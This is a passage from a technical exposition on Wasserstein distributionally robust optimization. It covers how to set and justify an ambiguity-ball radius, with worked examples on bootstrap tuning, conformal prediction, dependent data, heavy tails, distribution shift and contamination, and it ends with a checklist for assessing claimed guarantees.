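At the critical radius, the ball around P is just large enough to move all the mass to points where one of the losses is at its maximum. The worst case for that loss then equals its maximum, regardless of the data. For the linear losses and uniform data, the worst case reaches the maximum at the smallest radius for the loss that depends on only one coordinate, because that loss is at its maximum on a whole face of the cube. The W_2 distance from the uniform distribution to that face is √(1/3), or about 0.58, so the radius must stay below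 half of that, about 0.29. Azizian and colleagues include a factor of ½ in the squared distance, so in their units the critical radius is 0.41.

Their proof works with the dual problem, in which a price λ charges for moving mass.

1. Duality turns the worst case into a minimum over λ of λε² plus an average over the N observations.
2. If λ stays above some positive number, the functions inside this average are regular enough for the average to concentrate at the rate N^(−1/2). The proof never needs the distance between P̂ and P.
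3. The upper limit on the radius keeps λ positive. Once the worst case has reached the maximum loss, a larger ball cannot raise it, and the price falls to zero.

The theorem requires the data to lie strictly inside a bounded convex set and the losses to have bounded, smooth derivatives. The average squared gradient must also stay above a fixed positive number for every loss in the family. If a loss is flat at all the data points, moving the points by a small ε raises the loss only by order ε², which is too little to offset a sampling error of order N^(−1/2).

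Another assumption rules out losses that are nearly maximal far from their maximum points. The linear losses violate it because, on a square, ξ_1 + sξ_2 has its maximum at a single corner for every s > 0 but becomes nearly maximal along a whole edge as s approaches zero. A second theorem drops this assumption but adds another upper limit on the radius, which the paper does not compute. The constant in the lower limit also depends on P and on the family of losses, so the result gives a rate but not a radius that an analyst can calculate from the data.

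A radius ε above the minimum also protects against some change in the distribution after the data are collected. Let ε_N be the smaller radius, of order N^(−1/2), needed to cover sampling error. The bound holds for every distribution Q with W_2(P, Q)² ≤ ε(ε − ε_N). If ε is twice ε_N, the distribution can shift by up to 1.41ε_N. Gao's residual disappears only if the radius shrinks to zero, so his bounds are less suited to a fixed allowance for change.

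### The case for keeping coverage

An argument for coverage is that the smaller radii work only for losses specified in advance. The coverage guarantee of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn holds for any number of decisions, including those first considered after the data arrived.

Suppose we use the ball of radius 0.172 to assess a system that answers each new query with the closest stored observation. The loss is the distance between the query and that observation. Its sample average is zero, because every stored observation is its own closest match, so the certificate is at most 0.172. For uniform data, the true expected loss is at least 0.41 for every sample. If the ball contained the true distribution, the certificate would be at least as large as the true expected loss, even though this loss depends on the sample.

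The choice depends largely on the dimension of the data and whether the analyst can list the losses beforehand. For one bounded variable, coverage increases the radius so little that there is hardly any reason to give it up. In ten dimensions the increase is large, but independence between the coordinates can reduce it. The product centre's coverage radius of 0.28 for the ℓ1 distance is also valid for Euclidean distance, which is never larger. An analyst with ten independent coordinates can therefore have coverage for every loss at a radius of 0.28, compared with 0.172 for linear losses alone. If the coordinates are dependent and the losses are known, a task-specific radius seems the better choice.

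### Choosing the radius from the data

Many analysts choose the radius by trying several values on the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend this over their own formula, partly because the formula gives the same radius for every sample of a given size and so doesn't use the information about P in the sample.

One test of the idea uses a simulated portfolio of ten assets. Each asset's return is the sum of a shared random factor and an independent one of its own, and the assets with higher average returns are riskier. The objective is the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. With the ℓ1 distance, the worst case over a W_1 ball equals the sample value of this objective plus 51ε times the largest weight in the portfolio. A larger radius therefore favours diversification. At ε = 0.01, for example, the added amount is 0.051 for an equal split between the ten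 assets and 0.51 for a portfolio with everything in one asset.

In 200 simulations for each of several sample sizes, the true performance of the robust portfolio improved as the radius grew to a certain point, then got worse. Near that point, the share of samples in which the certificate held rose sharply towards 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern consistently but could not prove that it must occur.

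They use three methods to choose the radius, trying 28 values between 0 and 0.9.

In the hold-out method, the analyst fits a portfolio at each radius on 80% of the data and keeps the one that performs best on the other 20%. These portfolios tended to outperform those that minimised the sample average. But the robust optimal value at the chosen radius has no guarantee, because the analyst selected the radius for performance, not coverage.

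The analyst can still get a valid bound from the held-out data. The 28 portfolios depend only on the training data, so each one's average held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of its true loss. If N = 1000 and the loss is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that, with probability at least 0.95, the true loss of the chosen portfolio is at most its held-out average plus 0.126 times the range of the loss. Testing only the chosen portfolio on another 200 fresh observations reduces this margin to 0.087. Neither bound involves the ball, and each applies only to the portfolios tested.

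In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into five parts and repeats the hold-out procedure five times, using a different part for validation each time. The final fit uses all the data and the average of the five chosen radii. In the simulations, this performed slightly better than hold-out and made the certificates hold much more often, but it took five times as much computation. Every observation influences both the radius and the final portfolio, so neither the coverage argument nor the bound from held-out data applies, and the higher reliability is an experimental result for this market.

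**Bootstrap.** This method aims directly at a valid certificate.

1. Draw 50 new samples of size N from the data, with replacement. Each one leaves out about 37% of the original observations.
2. For each new sample and each radius, compute the robust portfolio and its certificate, and estimate the portfolio's true loss from the observations left out.
3. Choose the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds that estimate in at least 45 of the 50 cases, for a target of 90%.
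4. Use this radius to fit the final portfolio on the original data.

The target probability applies to the certificate for the chosen portfolio, not to coverage, and the method meets it only approximately. In the simulations, the certificates held noticeably more often than the 90% and 75% targets required. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest this may be because the new samples overlap and are not independent. They also used the bootstrap to choose a constant to add to the ordinary sample average, without any ball. The resulting certificates came close to the target, so an analyst who needs only a reliable bound for one portfolio may not need an ambiguity ball.

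The radii from all three methods shrank at roughly N^(−1/2), while the coverage formula for ten assets gives N^(−1/10). The faster rate is consistent with the task-specific theory, since the portfolio problem also uses a small family of losses. The radii that Felekis and colleagues tuned for DiRoCA lack a coverage guarantee for the same reason as the hold-out radii.

### A comparison with conformal prediction

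Conformal prediction doesn't need an ambiguity ball when the task is to find a threshold that a new observation will probably not exceed. For example, an engineer may want a limit on a robot's prediction error that holds for 90% of new cases. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches under the requirement that the threshold reach this 90% target in at least 95% of samples.

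The simplest threshold is the 90% quantile of the sample, which is too low in about half of samples. Conformal prediction corrects this by using a higher quantile. For N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality raises the level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) = 0.0387, so the threshold is roughly the 93.9% quantile. This threshold is valid for every distribution if the observations are independent draws from it.

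The robust method keeps the 90% quantile and adds a radius ε. It uses the distance W_∞, which is the furthest that any mass has to move under the best plan. If P lies in a W_∞ ball of radius ε, each of its quantiles is within ε of the corresponding sample quantile. Long and colleagues give a coverage radius for data on an interval where the density is at least m:

ε = (1/m) √( ln(2/δ)/(2N) ).

The analyst usually does not know m, and distributions with unbounded tails have no such positive minimum.

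The equivalent radius is the amount that the robust method would have to add to the sample's 90% quantile to reach the conformal threshold. At N = 1000, it is approximately 0.0387 divided by the density at the true quantile. It averages about 0.04 for a uniform distribution on [0, 1], 0.27 for a standard normal distribution and 0.50 for an exponential distribution with mean 1.

The equivalent radius controls one quantile but does not guarantee that the ball contains P. For the normal and exponential distributions, W_∞(P̂, P) is infinite because part of P's mass lies arbitrarily far beyond the largest observation. No W_∞ ball of finite radius therefore contains P in any sample, even though the conformal threshold reaches its target at least 95% of the time. For the uniform distribution, a ball of radius 0.0387 contains P in about 90% of samples rather than 95%, because containing P requires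 limiting errors in both directions, whereas the threshold misses its target only when it is too low.

Long and colleagues also test radii of the form r/√N, choosing an r for each distribution that is large enough to meet the 95% requirement in simulations. The table shows the average thresholds over 500 simulations with N = 1000.

| Distribution | True 90% quantile | Conformal threshold with Hoeffding's correction | Robust threshold with tuned radius |
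|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.900 | 0.939 | 0.931 (r = 1) |
| Standard normal | 1.282 | 1.550 | 1.404 (r = 4) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.303 | 2.800 | 2.483 (r = 6) |

The robust thresholds are closer to the true quantiles, but simulations that sample from P itself showed which values of r were large enough. An analyst who does not know P cannot run those simulations, and Long and colleagues say the guarantee no longer follows when the radius is chosen heuristically.

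The table also uses a loose form of the conformal correction. The number of observations below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution, and using its exact probabilities instead gives average thresholds of about 0.915, 1.37 and 2.47. These are slightly lower than the tuned robust thresholds, and the 95% guarantee still holds for every distribution.

For a single threshold, conformal prediction is the better default, as Long and colleagues also conclude. With fewer than 29 observations, even the exact correction gives an infinite threshold, because the largest observation is below the true 90% quantile in more than 5% of samples. The robust method always returns a finite threshold, but without a certified radius, that threshold has no stated probability of being high enough.

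## Checking the assumptions behind the radius

A radius has its stated coverage only if the assumptions in its derivation are true. The formulas so far require independent observations, a known limit on the range or tails of the data, and a distribution that stays the same between sampling and use. The product centre also requires independent components. If one of these assumptions fails by no more than a known amount, the analyst can often keep a valid bound by enlarging the radius.

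### Components that depend on each other

Let P⊗ be the product of the marginals of the true distribution P. The product empirical distribution P̂⊗ converges to P⊗ as N grows. If the components depend on each other, P⊗ differs from P, and the distance between them stays fixed as N grows. Once the radius falls below that distance, the probability that the ball contains P drops towards zero.

The total correlation I = KL(P, P⊗) measures the dependence and is zero only when the components are independent. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between P and P⊗ is at most √(I/2). Since W_1 is at most D times the total variation distance, the triangle inequality gives

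W_1(P̂⊗, P) ≤ W_1(P̂⊗, P⊗) + D√(I/2).

A total correlation of 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore requires an allowance of 0.0707D. This allowance can be almost exact. For example, two fair coins that show the same face in 57% of tosses have I = 0.01. If the distance between two outcomes is their largest difference in any coordinate, D is 1 and the true gap is 0.0705. For W_2, the allowance is D(I/2)^(1/4), or 0.27D.

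If the components of P are dependent, enlarging the Wasserstein hyperrectangle cannot make it contain P, because all its members are product distributions. A ball around P̂⊗ can contain P. The multi-transport hyperrectangle can too, if the analyst adds D_k√(I/2) to each W_1 limit ε_k, where D_k is the diameter of component k.

In the example with ten coordinates on the unit interval, dependence also invalidates the radius of 0.28, because its derivation assumes that all 10N entries of the table are independent. The sum of the ten DKW radii, 0.55, remains valid for P⊗ because the union bound over the ten columns doesn't require them to be independent. With the ℓ1 distance, D is 10, so a total correlation of 0.01 adds 0.71 to the radius. At N = 100,000, this addition is 13 times the sampling radius.

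If only two of the ten coordinates depend on each other, mass has to move only within that pair, so D is 2 and the allowance is 0.14. The analyst can also merge the pair into one two-dimensional component. Its radius shrinks a little more slowly than a single coordinate's, but no permanent error remains.

For normal components with standard deviation at most σ, the transport–entropy inequality for W_2 gives an allowance of σ√(2I), however many components there are. Two normal variables with correlation 0.14 have I = 0.01, so their allowance is 0.14σ. The true gap is 0.10σ.

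### What a test of independence leaves open

A test of independence checks whether the sample would be surprising if the components were independent, and a small or noisy sample rarely is. With 100 tosses of the two coins that match 57% of the time, a standard 5% test misses the dependence in roughly seven samples out of ten. With 1,000 tosses, the test almost always detects this dependence, but it misses a total correlation of 0.001 in about seven samples out of ten.

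Testing pairs of variables for independence can also miss dependence among three or more. Suppose two fair coins are flipped independently, and a third coin shows heads exactly when they match. Every pair of coins is independent, so pairwise tests can't detect the dependence at any sample size, even though I is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The analyst needs an upper confidence limit on I, or on the total variation distance between P and P⊗. For finite outcomes, the limit follows in three steps.

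1. Compute a total variation radius τ at which the ball around the joint table of outcomes contains P.
2. Under coverage, each marginal is within τ of its estimate, so P⊗ is within Kτ of P̂⊗.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between P and P⊗ is at most the distance between the joint table and P̂⊗, plus (K + 1)τ.

For two coins with N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, τ is 0.053. Even if the sample shows no dependence, the limit is 0.16, more than twice the gap for I = 0.01. For ten coins, τ is 0.59 and the limit is useless. The calculation also requires learning the joint distribution, which the product centre was meant to avoid.

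A parametric model gives a tighter limit. If two variables are jointly normal and their correlation in 1,000 observations is zero, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation is −0.062 to 0.062. I is then at most 0.002, and the W_2 allowance is 0.062σ. Without such a model, the best evidence is usually knowledge of how the components arise. Suppose K machines run independently except during power failures, which affect at most 1% of readings. P is then within 0.01 of a product distribution in total variation, and P⊗ is within 0.01K of that same distribution, so the W_1 allowance is at most 0.01(K + 1)D.

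*Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* calls independence reasonable when random inputs at different places in a network "do not essentially affect each other". But such inputs can still be dependent if they share a cause. For example, the same storm can change the output of two wind farms.

An analyst can check a particular loss directly by comparing its average over the real rows with its average over the recombined rows. For two glued coins and a loss of 1 when the faces differ, the averages are 0 and about 0.5.

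### Observations that depend on earlier ones

Readings from one machine or market often resemble the ones just before them. Fournier and Guillin extend their bound on the mean of T_p to such data. They assume that every observation has the same distribution P, and that the correlation between any function of one observation and any function of another k steps later is at most ρ_k. If the ρ_k have a finite sum, the mean shrinks at the same rate as for independent draws, but with a larger constant.

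Their proof shows where the loss occurs. For any region A, the variance of the share of observations in A is at most

( P(A)(1 − P(A))/N ) × ( 1 + 2ρ_1 + 2ρ_2 + … ).

When the draws are independent, only the first factor remains. The effective sample size of N dependent observations is therefore about N divided by the second factor. If ρ_k = 0.9^k, the second factor is 19, so 1,000 observations are equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

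A bound on the mean of W_1 must be converted into a tail bound before it gives a coverage radius. Fournier and Guillin leave concentration inequalities for dependent data to later work, saying that they would be much more complicated. On the unit interval, the mean of W_1 is at most 1/(2√53), or 0.069. For δ = 0.05, Markov's inequality multiplies this by 20, which gives a radius larger than the interval. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance gives a radius of 0.31, since W_1² is at most the integral of (F_N(x) − F(x))², which has a mean of at most 1/(4 × 53). If the draws were independent, the radius would be 0.043.

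Fournier and Guillin also cover Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain may start away from its long-run distribution if the ratio of the starting density to the long-run density has a finite q-th moment for some q above 2. For small p, the theorem states the rate N^(−p/d), but the proof replaces d with d(q + 1)/q throughout. With d = 10 and q = 3, the W_1 rate they prove is therefore N^(−1/13.3) instead of N^(−1/10).

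Boissard proves a full tail bound for a narrower class of chains. Each step must satisfy the W_1 transport–entropy inequality with a constant C. For any two starting points, the distributions of the next state must also be at most r times as far apart in W_1 as the points themselves, for some r below 1. The exponent in the bound contains N(1 − r)² instead of the N for independent draws. With r = 0.9, 1,000 observations seem to count as only 10 independent draws.

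The comparison is misleading because C describes the spread of a single step, and the long-run distribution is wider. Suppose each value in a series is 0.9 times the last plus independent normal noise. When the exponent is written in terms of the long-run variance, N(1 − r)² becomes N(1 − r)/(1 + r), which is again 53. For a long-run standard deviation of 1, the W_1 radius is 0.68, compared with 0.157 for independent draws.

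A plot of the correlation between successive readings reveals dependence of this kind but can miss other kinds. Suppose a machine switches between two operating modes about once every 100,000 readings. In 99% of cases, 1,000 consecutive readings come from a single mode and may look independent, even though the sample misses half of the distribution. To rule this out, the analyst can take one reading from each of many separate runs and let N be the number of runs.

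### Two systems measured together

Felekis and colleagues combine the failure probabilities of their two balls by multiplication. If each ball fails with probability 0.025, at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.975², or 0.0494. This calculation requires independent samples from the two systems. If each row of data records both systems at the same moment, an unusual event may distort both samples, so the analyst should use the union bound, which gives 0.05.

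The certificate for an abstraction map requires only that each ball contain its own system's environment, so it still holds after this change. Felekis and colleagues also place the joint environment of the two models near the product of the two noise samples, but that result fails if the two systems share a source of noise.

### Tails that no sample can reveal

*Structured ambiguity sets* lists three kinds of prior knowledge that an analyst can use to set a radius: the size of the support, the rate at which the tails decay, and bounds on moments. None of them can be learned from the sample alone, because most samples don't include a very rare outcome, even if it is extreme. Any fixed radius is therefore too small for some distribution that nearly always produces ordinary-looking samples.

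Papers often treat the tail constants as given. Felekis and colleagues assume only that the exponent α in the light-tail condition is above 0, but their W_2 formula needs α above 2, which excludes Gaussian noise. They give a separate result for Gaussian environments.

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, say that the two constants in the light-tails formula depend only on the tail exponent and the dimension. But Fournier and Guillin's constants also depend on the size of the exponential moment, and a change of units shows why they must. Recording bounded data in millimetres instead of metres multiplies every W_1 distance by 1,000 but leaves the exponent and the dimension unchanged, so constants that depended only on those two would give the same radius in both units.

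Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, call the assumptions behind Gao's faster rates "not easily verifiable".

An analyst can choose which kind of outside knowledge to rely on. For example, suppose that a repair time in hours has a mean square of at most 4 and that no repair can last more than 24 hours.

The physical limit gives D = 24, so the DKW radius for N = 1000 is 24 × 0.043 = 1.03. Truncation uses the moment bound instead.

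1. Choose a cut-off B before seeing the data and replace every longer time with B.
2. The truncated times lie between 0 and B, so their DKW radius is 0.043B.
3. Truncating P moves it by the average excess above B. For any time ξ, the excess is at most ξ²/(4B), so with a mean square of at most 4, the average excess is at most 1/B.
4. The total, 0.043B + 1/B, is smallest at B = 4.8, where it equals 0.41.

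The ball's centre is the empirical distribution of the truncated times. A third analyst might assume a W_1 transport–entropy constant of at most 2. The radius is then 0.157, as in the calculation for unbounded data.

| Assumption about the repair time | Radius for N = 1,000 | Radius for N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport–entropy constant at most 2 | 0.157 | 0.016 |
| Mean square at most 4, with truncation | 0.41 | 0.13 |
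| Never more than 24 hours | 1.03 | 0.10 |

The hardest assumption to justify gives the smallest radius. Truncation gives a smaller radius than the physical limit for the smaller sample but not for the larger one, because the truncation radius shrinks only as N^(−1/4). A physical limit seems the best choice when one exists and the sample is large enough, since an engineer can check it without statistics. The limit must apply to the quantity itself and not only to its measurement. For example, if a sensor cannot register more than 24 hours, a repair can still take longer than that.

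Some losses do not depend on how far the tail extends. If an insurer pays at most 5 on each claim, its loss depends only on the claim truncated at 5, so the DKW radius with D = 5 needs no assumption about larger claims.

### A distribution that changes after sampling

A sampling radius tends to zero as N grows, so it gives no lasting protection against later change. Let Q be the distribution at the time of use, and suppose that W_1(P, Q) is at most s. If ε_N is the sampling radius, the triangle inequality gives

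W_1(P̂, Q) ≤ ε_N + s.

On the unit interval with s = 0.05, the total radius is 0.093 for N = 1000 and 0.054 for N = 100,000. No amount of data from the old distribution brings it below 0.05.

Sometimes the cause of the change determines s. If a sensor may drift by up to 0.02, s = 0.02 for every W_p. If up to 2% of future cases may come from a new population, s is 0.02D for W_1 but √0.02·D, or about 0.14D, for W_2.

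Past changes can also guide the choice of s. Suppose last year's and this year's samples each have 1,000 observations on the unit interval, and their W_1 distance is 0.06. Both samples have sampling error, so with 95% confidence the change was at most 0.06 + 2 × 0.047, or 0.154. Next year's change could still be larger. If 20 yearly changes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the last exceeds the other 19 with probability at most 1/20, so s could be set to the largest of those 19. But few processes have a history that long and stable.

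A small sample from the new distribution Q may remove the need for s. With 100 observations, the DKW radius around the new sample is 0.136. The ball around the old sample of 1,000 is smaller only if s is below 0.093.

Li and colleagues study a method called robust satisficing, which has no radius. The analyst sets an acceptable loss τ and looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k·W_1(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q.

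With the stated probability, the loss after a shift of size s is then at most τ + k(ε_N + s). This bound covers every s, so the analyst need not choose s before making the decision. Computing the bound still requires a value for s, and the paper's main text does not explain how to estimate it.

Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over ambiguity balls, whose worst case rises as the radius grows to include the shifted distribution. But they assume a loss with slope at most L, and for such a loss the worst case over a W_1 ball also rises by at most L for each unit of radius. In their regression example, every robust satisficing solution also solves the ball problem at some radius.

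Li and colleagues' experiments do suggest that robust satisficing is easier to tune. The two methods had similar errors at their best settings, but within 15% of those settings the error reached 0.30 for the ball method and only 0.125 for robust satisficing. The evidence is narrow, because the simulated shift shrank both regression coefficients by 10%, from 2 and −1 to 1.8 and −0.9. Both methods shrink coefficients, so this kind of shift favours them over ordinary fitting, and Li and colleagues say they chose it for that reason.

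### Errors and outliers in the sample

Shift changes the distribution at use, whereas contamination changes the sample and therefore moves the centre of the ball. Nietert and colleagues allow for two kinds at once. An adversary replaces a share η of the observations with arbitrary values and moves the others by a total of at most ρ per observation in the sample. For bounded data, the centre moves by at most ηD + ρ in W_1, and the full radius becomes

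sampling radius + shift allowance + ηD + ρ.

On the unit interval with N = 1000, s = 0.05, η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.002, this radius is 0.105. If the analyst recovers noise terms from a causal model, ρ can also include errors from the estimated equations, provided those errors have a known limit. DiRoCA's contamination tests leave the training sample clean, so they concern the shift term.

For unbounded data, ηD is infinite, and a single wild value can move the empirical distribution as far as the adversary likes. The analyst then needs a more robust centre. Nietert and colleagues assume that the true variance is at most 1 in every direction. Their algorithm looks for directions in which the sample varies too much and filters out the points responsible. For any projection of the data onto k dimensions, the resulting W_1 error is of order

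√(kη) + ρ + a sampling term,

and the sampling term shrinks as N^(−1/max{k, 2}), up to logarithmic factors.

The first term appears because a distribution with variance 1 can have a share η of its mass at a distance of about 1/√η. Nobody can tell whether points at that distance are genuine or planted, and a wrong decision about them adds an error of η × 1/√η = √η. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order of the first two terms. With 1% outliers, √(kη) is 0.1 for k = 1 and 0.32 for k = 10. These figures leave out an unspecified constant, so they show how the error grows but do not give a radius.

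The analyst can instead use the outlier-robust Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest W_p that remains after altering a share η of one distribution. A ball in this distance can contain P despite the outliers, but the adversary can move a share η of the mass anywhere. The worst case for an unbounded loss is then infinite unless the analyst adds another restriction, such as a limit on the variance.

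### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

1. Find the distance and see whether the bound applies to W_p or T_p. Trying the formula on a fair coin exposes a missing root, because W_2 for a coin shrinks only as N^(−1/4).
2. Change the units. If the data double, a Wasserstein radius should double too. A formula that fails this test has lost a diameter or a tail constant.
3. Look for a number for every constant, and ask what outside knowledge supports it. A formula with unspecified constants gives a rate.
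4. Compare the radius with one that needs no data, such as half the diagonal of a cube that contains every possible observation.
5. Ask what counts as one independent observation. Readings from a single run may be worth far fewer than N.
6. If the centre is a product distribution, ask why the components should be independent. A test that found no dependence is weak evidence without an upper limit on I.
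7. Add up the failure probabilities of all the balls, and ask whether anyone chose the radius after looking at the data.
8. Check which losses the bound covers, and whether the loss at hand is one of them.
9. Look for separate allowances for later shift and for errors in the sample. If there are none, the guarantee applies only to clean data and an unchanged distribution.
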